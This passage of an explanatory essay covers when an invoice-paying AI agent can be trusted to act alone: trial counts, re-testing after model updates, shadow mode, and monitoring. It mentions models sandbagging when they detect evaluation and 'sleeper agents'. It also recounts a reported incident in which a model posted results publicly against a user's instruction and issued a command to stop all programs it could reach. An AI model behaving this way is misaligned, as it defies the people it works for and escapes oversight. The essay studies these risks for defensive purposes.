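The last column assumes that the agent fails at exactly the acceptable rate. An agent that fails 5% of the time will still reach 59 clean approvals in a row after an average of 392 approvals, because it can keep trying. Fifty-nine in a row gives 95% confidence that the agent fails less than 5% of the time only if it happens on the first attempt. The company could limit the number of attempts, or count every failure in the last several hundred approvals instead of resetting the count after each one.

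### When the record no longer applies

An agent's record applies only to the version that produced it. At 100 invoices a day, the company needs six working weeks to collect 3,000 trials. If the provider updates the model every month, no version will be in use long enough to collect that many.

The company could keep the old version for as long as the provider offers it, or spend perhaps an afternoon replaying its recorded invoices through the new version before switching. *Soei*, the scheme for coding agents, can demote an agent automatically if a replay shows worse results after a model upgrade. Like shadow mode, though, a replay can't show how suppliers would react to what the new version does.

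*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (ACCA) offers a way to decide how much of the old record still counts. It requires the evidence behind an agent's authority to be both valid and applicable. A genuine, properly conducted test may remain valid for years, but it is applicable only while the agent and its surroundings match the test's assumptions.

When something changes, the system finds the evidence that depended on it, then the claims that rested on that evidence, and finally works out whether the agent's authority should shrink. For the invoice agent, this might work as follows:

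| Change | Evidence that no longer applies | New limit on the agent |
|---|---|---|
| The company redesigns its letterhead | None | None |
| It starts buying from abroad | None, but the record doesn't cover foreign invoices | A clerk approves foreign payments |
| The bank replaces its payment software | Tests of sending payments | The agent fills in the form and a clerk sends it |
| The provider updates the model | Nearly all of it | A clerk approves every payment until new tests are complete |

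The same reasoning applies to an agent that learns on the job. Its memory and skills may change while its name and password stay the same, so ACCA doesn't assume that the agent keeps its old authority.

This is less wasteful than discarding the entire record after every change. But somebody has to list in advance what each piece of evidence depends on, and the system has to detect the change. If the provider updated the model without telling anyone, the agent would keep its authority. The company could catch some such updates by running the same few dozen test invoices every morning.

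An agent may also need to lose a power because it receives less information than before. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* proposes returning an agent to shadow mode after a change in the monitoring data it receives, and keeping it there until new replays and canary tests succeed. The invoice agent should likewise stop paying invoices on its own if it no longer receives the warehouse's delivery records.

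After a serious failure, the company shouldn't wait for the error rate to rise before it acts. Kaur considers how to tell whether a harmful output occurs once in 10,000 trials or once in 20,000. Finding one harmful output in 520 trials provides about 26 times as much evidence as finding none. A single payment to a thief is therefore enough reason to bring back the clerk's approval while the company investigates.

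### From advising to acting

An agent with an excellent record as an adviser may still perform badly once it can act. Before a company lets an agent make payments without a clerk's approval, it needs to know how often the agent would fail without review, but the approval record covers only payments that a clerk reviewed. Taneja and Weber say they know of no way to work out that failure rate from the approval record alone.

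Acting also involves problems that an adviser never meets. Suppose the agent sends a $4,000 payment and the bank's server doesn't reply. The agent has to find out whether the money went through. If it wrongly assumes the payment failed and sends it again, the supplier gets $8,000. The agent could have recommended the right amount 3,000 times without handling this problem once. A few hundred trials with a simulated bank that sometimes fails to reply would be more informative than another 3,000 recommendations.

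*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a system that helps scientists run large computing jobs. Its agents can read data and edit files in the user's own directories without approval, but they need approval to submit any job. Before the developers let an agent resubmit a repaired job unattended, they want evidence that it can do that particular task reliably without human correction.

Models can also strategically underperform when they recognise that they are being evaluated, as Kaur notes. Singh cites earlier research on this and on "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until a particular trigger appears.

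A simulated bank whose customers are called "Test Company 1" and "Test Company 2" gives the agent an obvious clue that it is being tested. Shadow mode uses real invoices, but the agent might still notice that its payments never appear in the bank balance. The company can make the test's tools and replies resemble the real ones, but it can't be sure it has removed every clue. This is another reason to start with small live payments under a strict daily limit.

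### A model that lost its access

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had withdrawn its staff's access to a model and then partly restored it. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the model could work on a problem by itself for very long periods, and the company had allowed only limited, monitored use. The model still did things that OpenAI's existing tests had not revealed.

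In one case, a user told the model to post its results only on Slack, the company's messaging system. The model had also read a public project's instructions to submit results on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and it posted them there. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but others had already seen the method and later used it.

OpenAI then paused all internal access to the model. It turned the incidents into new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions better during long tasks. It also added a monitor that looks at the whole course of a task, because a series of steps can produce an unacceptable result even if each step looks harmless. The monitor can pause the work and alert the user, who decides whether to continue.

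Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. It reports that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and it judged the ones they missed to be minor. Staff then regained limited access, and the model got back roughly the freedom it had before, under closer and continued monitoring.

This evidence has gaps. The model may not have attempted the same thing in the replay, as OpenAI acknowledges, so an uneventful replay doesn't prove that a safeguard worked. One of the "low-severity" actions was a command to stop every program the model had permission to stop on its machine. It did no damage because it timed out before running, but the company can't count on another timeout.

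OpenAI also says it saw no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks after it restored access, but it doesn't say how many tasks the model carried out. If there were 300 independent tasks, the rule of three would put the upper bound on the rate at about one serious incident per 100 tasks.
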